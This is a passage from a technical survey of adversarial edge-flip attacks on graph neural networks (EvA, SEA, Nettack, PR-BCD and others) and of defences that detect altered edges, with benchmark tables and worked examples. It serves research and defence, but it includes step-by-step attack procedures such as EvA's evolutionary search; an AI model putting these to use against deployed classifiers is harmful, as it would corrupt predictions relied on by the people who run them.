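| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
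| AtkSE | 73.7% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Without noisy copies | 74.5% | 75.1% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Without running total | 75.2% | 74.7% | 60.3% | 71.8% |
| Without path sampling | 74.6% | 75.3% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Each correction improves the attack by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Errors in the gradient therefore weaken Meta-Self only slightly. A defender's model also starts from random weights, so its edge gradients will vary in the same way. Averaging the gradients over several trained models would take less computation for the defender, who can do it once, than for the attacker, who would have to repeat it before every flip.

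### Influence functions for edge edits

None of these corrections estimates what happens to the weights when the victim retrains. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, do so without training the model again for each edge. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the validation nodes, their estimate of its change is

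(1/N) ∇_θ f · C⁻¹ Σ_v [∇_θ L_v(A) − ∇_θ L_v(A′)] + g_uv (1 − 2a_uv).

The last term is the flip score, with f as the loss. It accounts for the change in how information travels through the graph while the weights stay fixed, and the rest accounts for the change in the weights. The sum compares the N training nodes' loss gradients on the original graph A with those on the edited graph A′. The difference shows which way the edit pushes the weights. The matrix C approximates the curvature of the training loss and determines how far the weights move. Unlike the flip score, the sum uses the graph with the edge fully flipped.

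On Cora, with a four-layer GCN, the two parts were similar in size but only weakly correlated. If they were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the flip score alone would have a correlation of about 0.71 with their sum. An ordinary edge gradient therefore leaves out a large part of an edge's effect on a retrained model, which is consistent with the failure of Metattack's first-order version.

For single edits, the full estimate's correlation with the measured effect reached 0.95 in the best case. For 100 insertions made at once, its correlation with the measured effect on validation loss was 0.84. The estimates became less accurate as the number of edits grew. Heo and colleagues attribute this to larger shifts in the weights, which a first-order estimate can't capture.

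Heo and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning the trained model rather than retraining it from new random weights. The fine-tuning objective keeps the model close to its old weights and outputs, and they derived the estimate from that same objective. Training from scratch adds the random variation that AtkSE is meant to average out, so the estimate would probably correlate less with the loss of a victim model trained that way.

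Heo and colleagues also used the estimate as an attack, choosing the best edits from a random sample of 10,000 candidates. With a 5% budget, the attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 78.4%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 78.7%. The gap between the two attacks was larger on Citeseer (65.1% against 66.4% for PR-BCD) and PubMed (69.9% against 70.9%).

When Heo and colleagues edited the original Cora graph to lower the validation loss, test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%. An unattacked graph can thus contain edges that hurt the model, or lack edges that would help it, so finding that an edge is harmful does not show that an attacker added it.

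### EvA searches without gradients

If gradients poorly predict the damage from combinations of flips, an attack that tests whole combinations should find more damaging ones. EvA tests them with an evolutionary search in which each candidate is a complete list of flips.

1. Draw 1,024 random lists, each as long as the budget allows.
2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the victim's accuracy.
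3. Choose parents by comparing two random lists at a time and keeping the one that does more damage. Cut the parents' lists at random points and join the pieces into new lists.
4. Replace about 1% of the flips in the new lists. Each replacement must touch a node under attack, preferably one that the model still classifies correctly.
5. Keep the best lists and repeat for 500 rounds.

The search needs only the model's predictions, so it can minimise accuracy directly, which a gradient attack can't do because accuracy has no useful derivative. Each list takes memory in proportion to the budget. The search requires roughly half a million evaluations of the model, although the software can join many altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them together.

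The next table compares EvA with PR-BCD, which optimises fractional edge weights in random blocks. The victim is a GCN that was trained on Cora-ML without the test nodes and stayed fixed during the attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges at the attacked nodes.

| Attack | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
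| EvA | 74.8% | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |

At a 5% budget, EvA's lead is 13.5 points. *EvA* reports an average lead of about 11 points over the best earlier attack across all its experiments. Larger blocks or more rounds hardly improved PR-BCD, whereas EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

EvA's lead over PR-BCD depends heavily on the set-up. When the GCN trained on the whole graph, the lead was only about 2 points at a 15% budget, and PR-BCD was slightly ahead at 20%. On OGB-arXiv with a 1% budget, the basic version of EvA reduced accuracy to 66.9%, and PR-BCD reduced it to 66.3%. Attacking the nodes in separate groups let EvA reduce accuracy to 61.1%. PR-BCD also improved with this change, but EvA was still ahead.

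EvA's lead over PR-BCD also comes partly from its objective, not only from error in the gradients. In a simpler version of EvA's search, the GCN's accuracy at a 5% budget was 78.9% when the search optimized cross-entropy and 54.0% when it optimized accuracy. Most of EvA's advantage over the cross-entropy version therefore comes from its objective. PR-BCD used the tanh-margin loss, which is better than cross-entropy but still a substitute for accuracy.

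The comparison is fairer for attacks on single nodes, because both methods used the tanh margin there. PR-BCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes of Cora-ML and EvA failed on two. This pattern is consistent with gradients ranking single flips well but not capturing how flips combine.

Both attacks mostly used low-degree nodes, but EvA devoted more of its budget to nodes with high degrees and large margins. A defender who assumes that damaging edges always have the largest gradients could miss some of these flips.

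### Spectral Edge Attacks

*SEA* (Wang, 2025) chooses edges by geometry instead. It builds a second graph that links each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar hidden vectors in a trained GCN. It then uses eigenvectors to find coordinates that differ a lot between neighbours in the original graph but little between neighbours in the second. A pair's score is the squared distance between its two nodes in 16 such coordinates. One version of the attack deletes the edges with the lowest scores. The other adds high-scoring edges between correctly classified test nodes and nodes of other classes.

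On Citeseer, a fixed GCN started at 70.0% accuracy. Deleting 5% of the edges with SEA lowered this to 66.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 67.9%. When 30% were deleted, the accuracies were 65.5% and 67.1%. Using SEA to add 682 edges, about 15% of the original number, lowered accuracy to 66.7%. These drops are small for such budgets. Wang does not compare the added edges with random edges between classes or with a gradient attack, so it is unclear how much the spectral score contributes. The results show that SEA can choose harmful edges without gradients, but not that its choices are as harmful as a gradient attack's.

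### The 2026 benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from researchers testing their own attack. Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks, including a simple baseline of their own, under one protocol. They used 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to choose settings for the models. Earlier studies often attacked a model with fixed settings, but when Ngo and colleagues tuned a GIN victim, SGA's success rate changed by about 15 points on average.

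The experiments used five random splits of each graph, with three runs per split. Each run had 50 targets, drawn from nodes that the model classified correctly: the ten with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest degrees, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest margins, and ten chosen at random. The usual practice, which began with Nettack, is to take ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and 20 at random. In a citation graph, that selection includes few high-degree nodes.

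The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and trains no surrogate. It selects nodes by their degree and features, then changes edges that connect to them. It attacked 50 targets on Cora with one flip each in 0.17 seconds, while PR-BCD took 159 seconds. The table gives the share of targets that a fixed GCN misclassified after one flip.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% |
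| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% |

Every gradient attack beat the baseline by a wide margin, so gradients clearly carry information about the damage. The attacks also did about as well as Nettack, which measures exactly how each flip affects its surrogate. So for a single flip, the error of the straight-line estimate seems to matter less than the difference between the surrogate and the victim. But with two to five flips, Nettack was the strongest attack in 36 of 48 comparisons across four types of victim.

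The table also shows that one well-chosen flip often fails. Even PR-BCD failed on about two thirds of the targets in Cora, although a fifth of the targets were chosen because they had the smallest margins.

High-degree targets were the hardest to attack. After retraining, their average misclassification rate was between 5% and 28%, depending on the attack and the victim model. This fits the factor 1/√d_u in the one-layer formula. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the strength of attacks. But part of the contrast comes from the budget, because they allowed at most five flips regardless of degree, while Zügner and colleagues let Nettack change two more edges than the target had.

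The baseline did better in other settings. With one flip, it was the strongest attack on Citeseer and PubMed against PNA, a network that combines several ways of pooling neighbours. With five flips against a GCN on OGB-arXiv, its success rate was 36.7%, close to PR-BCD's 39.3% but far below SGA's 58.7%. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD well ahead of SGA on this graph, but they let PR-BCD use the victim model's gradients, whereas Ngo and colleagues gave it a separately trained surrogate.

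The ranking of attacks also changed on Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs of Wikipedia pages in which edges often join different classes. With one edge flip, FGA fooled a fixed GCN on 62.4% of targets on each graph, while Nettack fooled it on 1.9% and 3.1%. Nettack's linear surrogate can't be the whole reason for its low rates, because SGA also uses one and reached 52.0% and 45.5%.

### What a large gradient shows about an edge

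On an ordinary GCN, a high flip score is good evidence that flipping the edge would raise the chosen loss if the weights and the rest of the graph stay fixed. Whether the prediction changes also depends on the target's margin and degree. Even the flip with the largest gradient can leave a well-connected node's predicted class unchanged.

A small gradient is weaker evidence that flipping an edge is harmless. A ReLU can make the gradient zero even when the full flip would change the output, and a very confident prediction can shrink the gradient. The flip may also do damage only in combination with other flips, or by changing the weights the model learns in training.

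For a defender, the straight-line error is the easiest of these problems to avoid. An attacker on Cora has to rank 3.7 million node pairs, but a defender looking for added edges only has to check the 5,429 or so edges that exist. At a millisecond per run, deleting each edge separately and measuring the change in the loss would take about five seconds. This gives the exact effect of each single deletion, but it still treats the weights as fixed and tests only one edge at a time.

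## Detecting altered edges by their gradient or influence

A defender who has only the altered graph can score each edge by its gradient, or by the measured effect of deleting it, and treat the highest-scoring edges as suspect. EdgePruner's results showed that some attack edges stand out this way. But a high score means only that an edge strongly affects the model, and many edges that no attacker added affect it just as much.

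### The simplest gradient detector

The simplest version of the idea has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the received graph, or take the one already in use.
2. Choose a loss and run a backward pass to get the gradient of every existing edge.
3. Rank the edges by absolute gradient.
4. Inspect or delete the edges at the top.

Computing the gradient of the loss for each edge is routine. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the absolute gradient of a node classifier's loss to measure the importance of every edge and every unconnected pair of nodes, though not to detect attacks.

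A limited search found no published detector that flags edges solely because a classifier's loss gradient exceeds a threshold. The closest methods are EdgePruner's gradient-only version, which uses a contrastive loss, and Li and colleagues' GUARD, which looks for nodes whose new edges would have the largest gradients. Nobody seems to have measured how well the simple detector works, so the argument for each of its settings is based on how gradients behave.

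The first setting is the quantity to differentiate. Cross-entropy with predicted labels gives tiny gradients where the model is confidently wrong. The classification margin avoids this because it leaves out the softmax. In the earlier two-class example, cross-entropy ranked three attack edges contributing −3 each far below an ordinary edge contributing 1 at an uncertain node. With the margin, the gradient sizes are 3 and 1, so the attack edges rank first. In a GCN, degree normalisation would still lower the ranking of attack edges at well-connected nodes.

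The defender also has to choose between a threshold and a ranking. The size of a gradient depends on the loss, the length of training and the random initial weights, so a threshold that suits one model may flag nothing in another. A ranking avoids this problem, but a defender who inspects the 100 highest-ranked edges of an unattacked graph will inspect 100 unaltered edges. An older copy of the graph that is known to be clean would help, because the defender could set the threshold to flag, say, 1% of its edges.

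Finally, the loss can be taken at one node or summed over all nodes. If an edge's gradient is 0.4 for one node's loss and -0.4 for another's, the two cancel in the sum. Computing a separate gradient for each node avoids this but takes 2,708 backward passes on Cora, one per node. A graph classifier makes one prediction per graph, so one pass is enough.

### Honest edges that rank high

Suppose a node in the two-class example is classified correctly only because of one neighbour with value 3. The margin gradient of the edge to that neighbour has the same size and sign as an attack edge's. Measuring the exact effect of deleting each edge would not distinguish them either, because the unaltered edge is just as influential.

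A test on molecules shows the same problem. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used gradients to select the most important 20% of atoms in unattacked molecules, most of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The score is high if removing these atoms changes the prediction but keeping only these atoms preserves it. On Tox21, selecting atoms by gradient scored 60 points out of 100 higher than selecting them at random for a GCN, and 49 points higher for a graph attention network. A gradient detector would flag the bonds of these atoms, although nobody had altered them. On ChemHIV, the advantage was only 2 to 10 points, so the gradients there gave little information about what the classifier used.

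### Removed edges are missing from the list

A detector that scores existing edges cannot find an edge that the attacker removed. This limitation matters less for attacks that mostly add edges. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) let Nettack flip five edges per target on Cora, and on average 1.14 of the five flips were removals. For GOttack, a recent attack that connects the target to nodes with particular roles in their local neighbourhoods, the average was 0.30.

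To find removed edges, the defender has to score unconnected pairs of nodes, and Cora has about 3.66 million of them. A large gradient on an unconnected pair shows that adding the edge would change a prediction, but this is also true of many pairs of papers that never cited each other. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the unconnected pairs would produce about 3,660 false reports.

### How many reports would be correct

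When few edges are altered, most of the edges flagged by even a fairly accurate detector can be unaltered. For example, if a graph has 5,000 edges and 50 are altered, a detector that flags 80% of altered edges and 5% of unaltered ones will flag 40 altered edges and about 248 unaltered ones. Only 14% of the flagged edges are altered. The next table shows results for different numbers of altered edges at the same two rates.

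| Edges checked | Altered edges | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4 | 250 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 40 | 248 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 200 | 238 | 46% |
| 8, all at one node | 4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 94% |

With 50 altered edges, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% before half the reports were correct.

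The last row shows why it helps to start from a prediction that already looks wrong. If an attacker doubled a node's edges from four to eight, half of the edges to be scored are ones the attacker added. The 94% is optimistic, though, because a node with few neighbours usually depends heavily on each of them, so more than 5% of its original edges would probably score high.

The harm from a false report depends on what the defender does with it. In a social network, 248 false reports could mean hundreds of wrongly accused users. Deleting the same edges automatically may do little harm, since randomly deleting 5% of Citeseer's edges lowered a GCN's accuracy by only about two points in Wang's tests. Deleting unaltered edges with large gradients could lower accuracy further, because they probably matter more than random ones.

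### How GNNExplainer learns an edge mask

GNNExplainer is a widely used tool that explains a single prediction of a graph neural network by looking for a small set of edges that supports it. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested whether that set contains the edges an attacker added.

The method gives each edge a trainable number M_uv, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a weight between 0 and 1. It then minimises

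−log p_ŷ(A ⊙ σ(M), X),

where ŷ is the class that the model predicted, p_ŷ is the probability of that class, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two matrices. The model's own weights stay fixed.

1. Start with random values in M.
2. Multiply every edge by its mask weight and run the model on the weakened graph.
3. Adjust M by gradient descent to make the predicted class more likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the edges with the largest weights. Fan and colleagues kept 20.

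The derivative of this loss with respect to M_uv is the edge gradient on the weakened graph, multiplied by σ(M_uv)(1 − σ(M_uv)). GNNExplainer therefore accumulates edge gradients over many graphs with fractional edge weights, much as the PGD attack does to select which edges to flip.

The mask also uses the sign of the gradients, unlike a ranking by absolute gradient. Edges that support the predicted class gain weight, and edges that oppose it lose weight. After a successful attack the predicted class is wrong, so the attack edges should gain weight while unaltered edges that support the true class lose it. If the prediction is correct, those unaltered edges gain weight instead. The mask cannot recover removed edges, because it multiplies A and leaves zero entries at zero.

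### What GNNExplainer found

Fan and colleagues first used Nettack to add edges to target nodes in Citeseer and Cora. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time, and GNNExplainer ranked the added edges highest for low-degree targets.

The main experiment used 40 targets per graph, a fixed GCN and attacks that could add as many edges as the target had neighbours. It also included ACM, a graph that links papers if they share an author. The table compares Nettack with two other attacks, a version of FGA that aims for a chosen wrong class and one that adds random edges to nodes of that class. Precision is the share of the explainer's top 15 edges that the attacker had added, and recall is the share of added edges that appear in the top 15. F1 combines the two. NDCG gives more credit to added edges nearer the top, and 100% means a perfect order.

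| Graph | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall | F1 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Random edges | 56% | 10.0% | 63.8% | 16.4% | 39.2% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 99% | 10.2% | 66.5% | 17.1% | 38.5% |
| Citeseer | FGA | 100% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Cora | Random edges | 63% | 10.5% | 55.4% | 17.0% | 34.2% |
| Cora | Nettack | 100% | 12.8% | 63.8% | 20.6% | 36.5% |
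| Cora | FGA | 100% | 16.1% | 72.8% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| ACM | Random edges | 64% | 9.3% | 34.1% | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| ACM | Nettack | 98% | 13.0% | 43.7% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| ACM | FGA | 100% | 11.9% | 38.3% | 14.4% | 38.2% |

The low precision is partly due to the list's length. If the attacker added three edges, a list of 15 can't have a precision above 20%.

Recall is much higher, but a random list of edges might do nearly as well. Suppose a target has three honest neighbours and three added ones, and each of the six has three other edges. In a two-layer GCN, only these 24 edges can carry information to the target. A random list of 15 would contain 62.5% of the attack edges on average, with an F1 of about 21% and an NDCG of about 34%. These numbers are close to the results for Nettack on Citeseer and Cora. Fan and colleagues did not report a random ranking, so it is unclear how much GNNExplainer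 contributed on these two citation graphs. ACM nodes have about nine neighbours on average, so their neighbourhoods are much larger and a recall of 44% is probably well above chance.

On Citeseer, GNNExplainer found the edges Nettack chose about as often as random edges to the same class (an F1 of 17.1% against 16.4%). The random edges misled the model for more than half the targets, so they were influential too. A genuine citation to a paper on another topic might therefore look just as suspicious.

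FGA's edges were easier to find than Nettack's on Citeseer and Cora, though not on ACM. This is consistent with how FGA selects edges, which is by their gradient, here in the same model that GNNExplainer then examined. Edges chosen with a surrogate model might be harder to spot.

Fan and colleagues repeated the test on Citeseer with PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many predictions. Its recall was only 40.5% for Nettack, but still well above the 27.4% for random edges. They also showed that an attacker can make the added edges harder for an explainer to detect.

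### From an explanation to a repair

A defender could also use explanations to repair the graph. In *GISExplainer*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) build an explanation one connected edge at a time, accounting for how groups of edges jointly raise or lower the predicted probability. They attacked ten test nodes from Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with Nettack and with RL-S2V, an attack that learns by trial and error which edges to change. They then treated the explanation as the damaged part of the graph and repaired it with a rule based on the assumption that neighbouring nodes are similar.

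The repairs improved the classifier's accuracy, but with ten targets, a single node can shift the accuracy by ten points. Some of the improvement may also come from the similarity rule, which could find unlikely neighbours without an explanation. The method is slow, taking 3,154 seconds on average to explain five test nodes on Cora.

### Do attacks and explanations choose the same edges?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the overlap between attacks and explanations has a theoretical basis. They study counterfactual explanations, which are minimal sets of edge changes that would alter a prediction. They hypothesize that the edges a successful attack adds closely resemble such an explanation.

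If an attack changes the prediction and all its flips are necessary, those flips are by definition a counterfactual explanation, but there may be other such explanations. If either of two new edges would change the prediction alone, each is a complete explanation, and an attack that adds one does not overlap with an explanation that uses the other. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues assume that influence has diminishing returns, but that assumption does not make the minimal set of flips unique.

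Their proof relies on the gradient of the classification margin. They claim that a PGD attack mainly selects the edges with the largest absolute gradients, and that explanation methods mark the same edges as important. This is wrong without a condition on the gradient's sign. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the margin with two flips, where two absent edges have margin gradients of +0.9 and −0.8, and two existing edges have −0.7 and +0.5. Adding the +0.9 edge or removing the −0.7 edge would raise the margin, so the attacker adds the −0.8 edge and removes the +0.5 edge, which has the smallest absolute gradient of the four.

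The proof initially requires a negative gradient for an addition, which is the right condition. Its conclusion drops this condition and equates ranking by absolute gradient with ranking by effectiveness. Dang and colleagues avoid this mistake by ranking edges with the flip score.

Even with the correct signs, the argument is only approximate, because it treats a two-layer GCN as piecewise linear in the edges and leaves out the fact that PGD sums gradients over many graphs with fractional edge weights.

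In the experiment behind the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues used GOttack rather than PGD. They attacked 280 correctly classified nodes in Cora, with up to five edge flips per node, and succeeded on 225. Because most existing counterfactual methods can't add edges, the researchers ran GNNExplainer on the attacked graph instead. This doesn't test the hypothesis, which concerns explanations made before the attack, but it suits a defender, who has only the attacked graph.

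| Comparison of attack edges with the explanation | 225 successful attacks | 55 failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (lower means more similar) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Largest shared subgraph (higher means more similar) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of learned graph vectors (higher means more similar) | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Successful attacks resembled the explanations more closely on all three measures. The difference was large for the learned vectors, which can be similar even when two subgraphs share no edges, and much smaller for the measures that compare structure directly. None of the three measures shows what share of the attack edges an inspector would find.

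If the weights are fixed and an attacker only added edges, deleting those edges restores the original prediction. A defender could therefore also look for predictions that change after a few deletions. Zhang and colleagues used CF-GNNExplainer to search for such deletions on 280 correctly classified Cora nodes and found them for 54. At that rate, the test would flag about 500 unattacked nodes in the whole graph. The number could be higher, because the same method changed 49% of predictions in their main comparison on Cora.

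### Pruning edges by kernel complexity

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, score edges by influence without using a trained classifier. Their method, KCES, averages each node's features with its neighbours' as a GCN does and scales the result to length one. For nodes i and j, let s_ij be the cosine similarity of these averaged features. The method computes

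H_ij = s_ij (π − arccos s_ij) / 2π

for every pair and combines the values into a single number for the graph,

complexity = 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / N.

The vector y contains a numerical label for each node. KCES gets these labels by clustering the averaged features, so it can compute the score without true labels.

Complexity is low when similar nodes have similar labels. For two nodes with s_12 = 0.9, H_11 = H_22 = 0.5 and H_12 ≈ 0.385. The complexity is about 2.3 if both labels are 1, but about 17.5 if one is 1 and the other is −1, because a model would then have to separate two nearly identical nodes.

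An edge's score is the absolute change in complexity when KCES deletes it:

KC(i, j) = |complexity of the graph − complexity without the edge|.

KCES calculates this score for every edge and deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores. The score measures the effect of deleting an edge completely, so it does not have the linear approximation error of a gradient.

However, the absolute value discards the direction, so an edge whose deletion would make the graph harder to learn can score as high as one whose deletion would make it easier. This may help, because the clustering uses the altered graph and can put a heavily attacked node in the wrong cluster. The attack edges then agree with the node's label, so deleting one raises the complexity. A rule that deleted only edges that increase complexity would miss them.

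Jia and colleagues motivate the score with a bound on test error. For a wide two-layer network and true labels, they show that the error after deleting an edge is at most

√complexity + √KC(i, j) + a small term.

This bound gets worse as the edge's score rises. On its own, it would be a reason to delete low-scoring edges, so the case for deleting high-scoring edges has to come from experiments.

The most direct experiment used graphs altered by Metattack, which shifted the edge scores on Cora and PubMed upwards. Deleting the highest-scoring edges gave better accuracy than deleting random edges, and deleting the lowest-scoring edges gave the worst. The comparison with random deletion shows that the ranking made a difference, not just the sparser graph.

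The next table shows the accuracy of a GCN with and without KCES. Metattack could change 25% of the edges. Nettack attacked nodes with more than ten neighbours, and its columns show accuracy on those nodes.

| Graph | No attack, GCN | No attack, KCES | Metattack, GCN | Metattack, KCES | Nettack, GCN | Nettack, KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7% | 84.0% | 53.1% | 83.0% | 57.8% | 82.2% |
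| Citeseer | 72.5% | 73.0% | 57.6% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| PubMed | 85.7% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 86.5% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| Pol.Blogs | 95.7% | 96.0% | 63.1% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 96.5% |
| Flickr | 56.2% | 76.3% | 36.9% | 76.6% | 38.8% | 73.5% |

KCES undid nearly all of Metattack's damage on the three citation graphs. On Cora, the best of the other defences reached 75.3% under the same attack. Against Nettack, another defence did slightly better than KCES on Citeseer and Flickr.

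These accuracies do not show how many of the deleted edges were attack edges. On Flickr, KCES raised accuracy by 20 points even without an attack, so many of the original edges must have been lowering the GCN's accuracy. Some of the recovery after an attack could therefore come from deleting original edges.

The attack was also large. If Metattack used its whole 25% budget to add edges, a fifth of the edges in the received graph would be adversarial, compared with 1% in the base-rate example. Jia and colleagues chose the share of edges to delete by trying values from 10% to 90% and comparing accuracy on validation nodes. In the base-rate example, with 50 altered edges among 5,000, even the smallest share would delete 500 edges, at least 450 of them unaltered. The search also requires labels and a trained model for each value, so only the scoring step avoids training.

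The exact clustering seems to matter little. Changing the number of clusters from 2 to 30 kept accuracy on the attacked Cora graph between 79.9% and 81.3%. KCES is fast because it updates only a small neighbourhood for each deletion. On PubMed, scoring and training together took 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for training alone. On OGB-arXiv, accuracy with KCES was 69.3% without an attack and 58.6% after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, so a substantial part of the damage remained. Jia and colleagues expect less benefit on graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes.

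Other detectors learn to recognize attack edges instead of ranking edges by influence. Examples include the edge scorer in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and the detection pipeline in *EDoG* (2022), which the next section covers.

### Explanations can change while the prediction stays the same

An inspector who relies on explanations needs them to be stable. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tested this on synthetic graphs with known correct explanations. They measured accuracy as the number of edges in both the correct and the computed explanation, divided by the number in either. On one graph, fewer than six carefully chosen flips per node lowered PGExplainer's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38, while the model's predictions almost never changed. Fifteen random flips had almost no effect on PGExplainer's accuracy.

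Explanations were also less accurate on the original graphs for nodes that the model classified with more than 90% confidence. This is a problem for detection because a strong attack can leave the model very confident in the wrong class.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that changing two edges could replace up to 70% of the edges in an explanation without changing the prediction. In their hypothetical example, a social network uses a graph neural network to find malicious accounts, and someone adds links between a malicious account and several ordinary users. The model still flags the right account, but the explanation now points to the ordinary users, so an inspector who trusts it would investigate them.

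## Detectors that use other signals, and attackers who know the defence

Gradient and influence scores measure how much an edge matters to a model. Other detectors measure how unusual an edge is, for example whether it joins two nodes with little in common. These detectors can distinguish an attack edge from an equally influential unaltered edge. But unaltered edges can be unusual too, and an attacker who knows what the defender measures can choose edges that look ordinary.

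### Feature similarity

Attacks on citation graphs often link papers on different topics, which tend to share few words. Wu and colleagues, who tested integrated gradients as an attack, also proposed a defence based on this pattern, called Jaccard-GCN. For each edge, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two papers, which is the number of words in both divided by the number in at least one. If the papers have 20 and 25 words and share three, their similarity is 3/42 ≈ 0.07. Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose similarity is below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN.

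GNNGuard puts the filter inside the model. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of each edge's two nodes and drops or weakens the edge if the similarity is low. It also smooths the resulting edge weights from layer to layer.

In *Grimm*, Liu, Li and colleagues tested Jaccard pruning against Metattack with a budget of 20%. Pruning raised accuracy from 59.0% to 73.2% on Cora and from 62.7% to 66.9% on Citeseer. These are good gains for a very simple rule that needs no labels or trained model.

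However, the threshold is hard to set. Fan, Chen and colleagues found in *TopFeaRe* that Metattack increases the feature differences between linked nodes, but they point out that the defender has no way to know how many edges to remove. A strict threshold deletes genuine citations between papers that use different vocabulary.

Filtering edges by feature similarity fails more badly where genuine edges usually join dissimilar nodes. In a payment network, a fraudster may deal mostly with ordinary customers, so the filter would delete the edges that reveal the fraud. An attacker could also add edges between similar accounts, which the filter would keep. The same problem arises in molecules, where bonds between carbon and oxygen are normal. The filter also can't work if nodes have no features, and it can't restore an edge that the attacker removed.

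### EDoG: link prediction and graph generation

*EDoG* looks for edges that the rest of the graph makes improbable. It needs no examples of attacks and works as follows.

1. Train a link predictor to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. It uses a GCN's node vectors and five simpler measures, such as the number of common neighbours.
2. Train a graph generator that rebuilds small neighbourhoods by adding one edge at a time. Train a second one after removing the half of the edges that the link predictor rates least likely. Edges to which the generators give a low probability are suspicious.
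3. Predict every node's class and describe each edge by the mix of classes around its two ends. A one-class support vector machine, which learns where most examples lie, then scores how far each edge is from the rest.
4. Average the scores, but use the one from step 3 only if the two nodes' degrees add up to more than six.

Step 3 is needed because attack edges can make each other look normal. If a node has three neighbours in one class, a single new edge to another class stands out. If the attacker adds three edges to that other class, each stands out less because the other two match it, but the node's mix of neighbour classes becomes unusual.

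The tests used a single added edge, several edges added by Nettack at or near a target, and Metattack with a 5% budget. The table gives the AUC for ranking attack edges above unaltered ones, averaged over Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of transaction rules. The Katz index is a much simpler score that counts the walks between two nodes, giving less weight to longer walks.

| Attack | Katz index | EDoG |
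|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Several edges at the target | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Several edges away from the target | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Metattack | 0.70 | 0.73 |

EDoG clearly beats the Katz index only when the attacker adds several edges at the target. Its performance also varies widely between graphs, which the averages don't show. Against Metattack, its AUC was 0.97 on the company's graph, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, where it did hardly better than guessing.

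Even with a high AUC, an inspector may have to check many original edges before finding the attack edge. On Cora, a version chosen for the single-edge attack reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that, on average, about 490 of the 5,429 original edges would rank above the attack edge.

The generators also depend on mostly clean training data. *EDoG* reports that more than 90% of the neighbourhoods contained no attack edge, even under Metattack. This is surprising, because if 5% of edges were attack edges spread evenly, a neighbourhood with 20 edges would be clean only 36% of the time. The tests covered only added edges.

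### DeepInsight: statistics of a node's surroundings

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, try to detect attacked nodes instead of attack edges. They compute 17 statistics for each node. Six describe the node itself, including its degree and clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked). The other eleven describe the subgraph within two steps of the node. The researchers then train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate attacked nodes from clean ones.

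The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.91 for Nettack, at least 0.92 for Metattack and at least 0.97 for GradArgmax. The four most informative statistics did almost as well as all 17. For Nettack, these usually included the target's degree and betweenness centrality, which both tend to rise as the attack adds edges. An attack can therefore preserve the degree distribution of the whole graph and still be detectable from the target's own statistics.

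GradArgmax could only delete edges here, so the result shows that this kind of detector can detect deletions. But the test was easy, because GradArgmax could delete two edges, and on the three citation graphs most of the successfully attacked nodes had no edges left. A detector could find them by looking for isolated nodes, although an unattacked graph may also contain some.

DeepInsight also needs labelled examples of attacked and clean nodes, and Zhu and colleagues used only successful attacks. An inspector can use DeepInsight to decide where to look, but not to identify which edge to remove.

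### GOOD-AT and HideNSeek: learning from generated attacks

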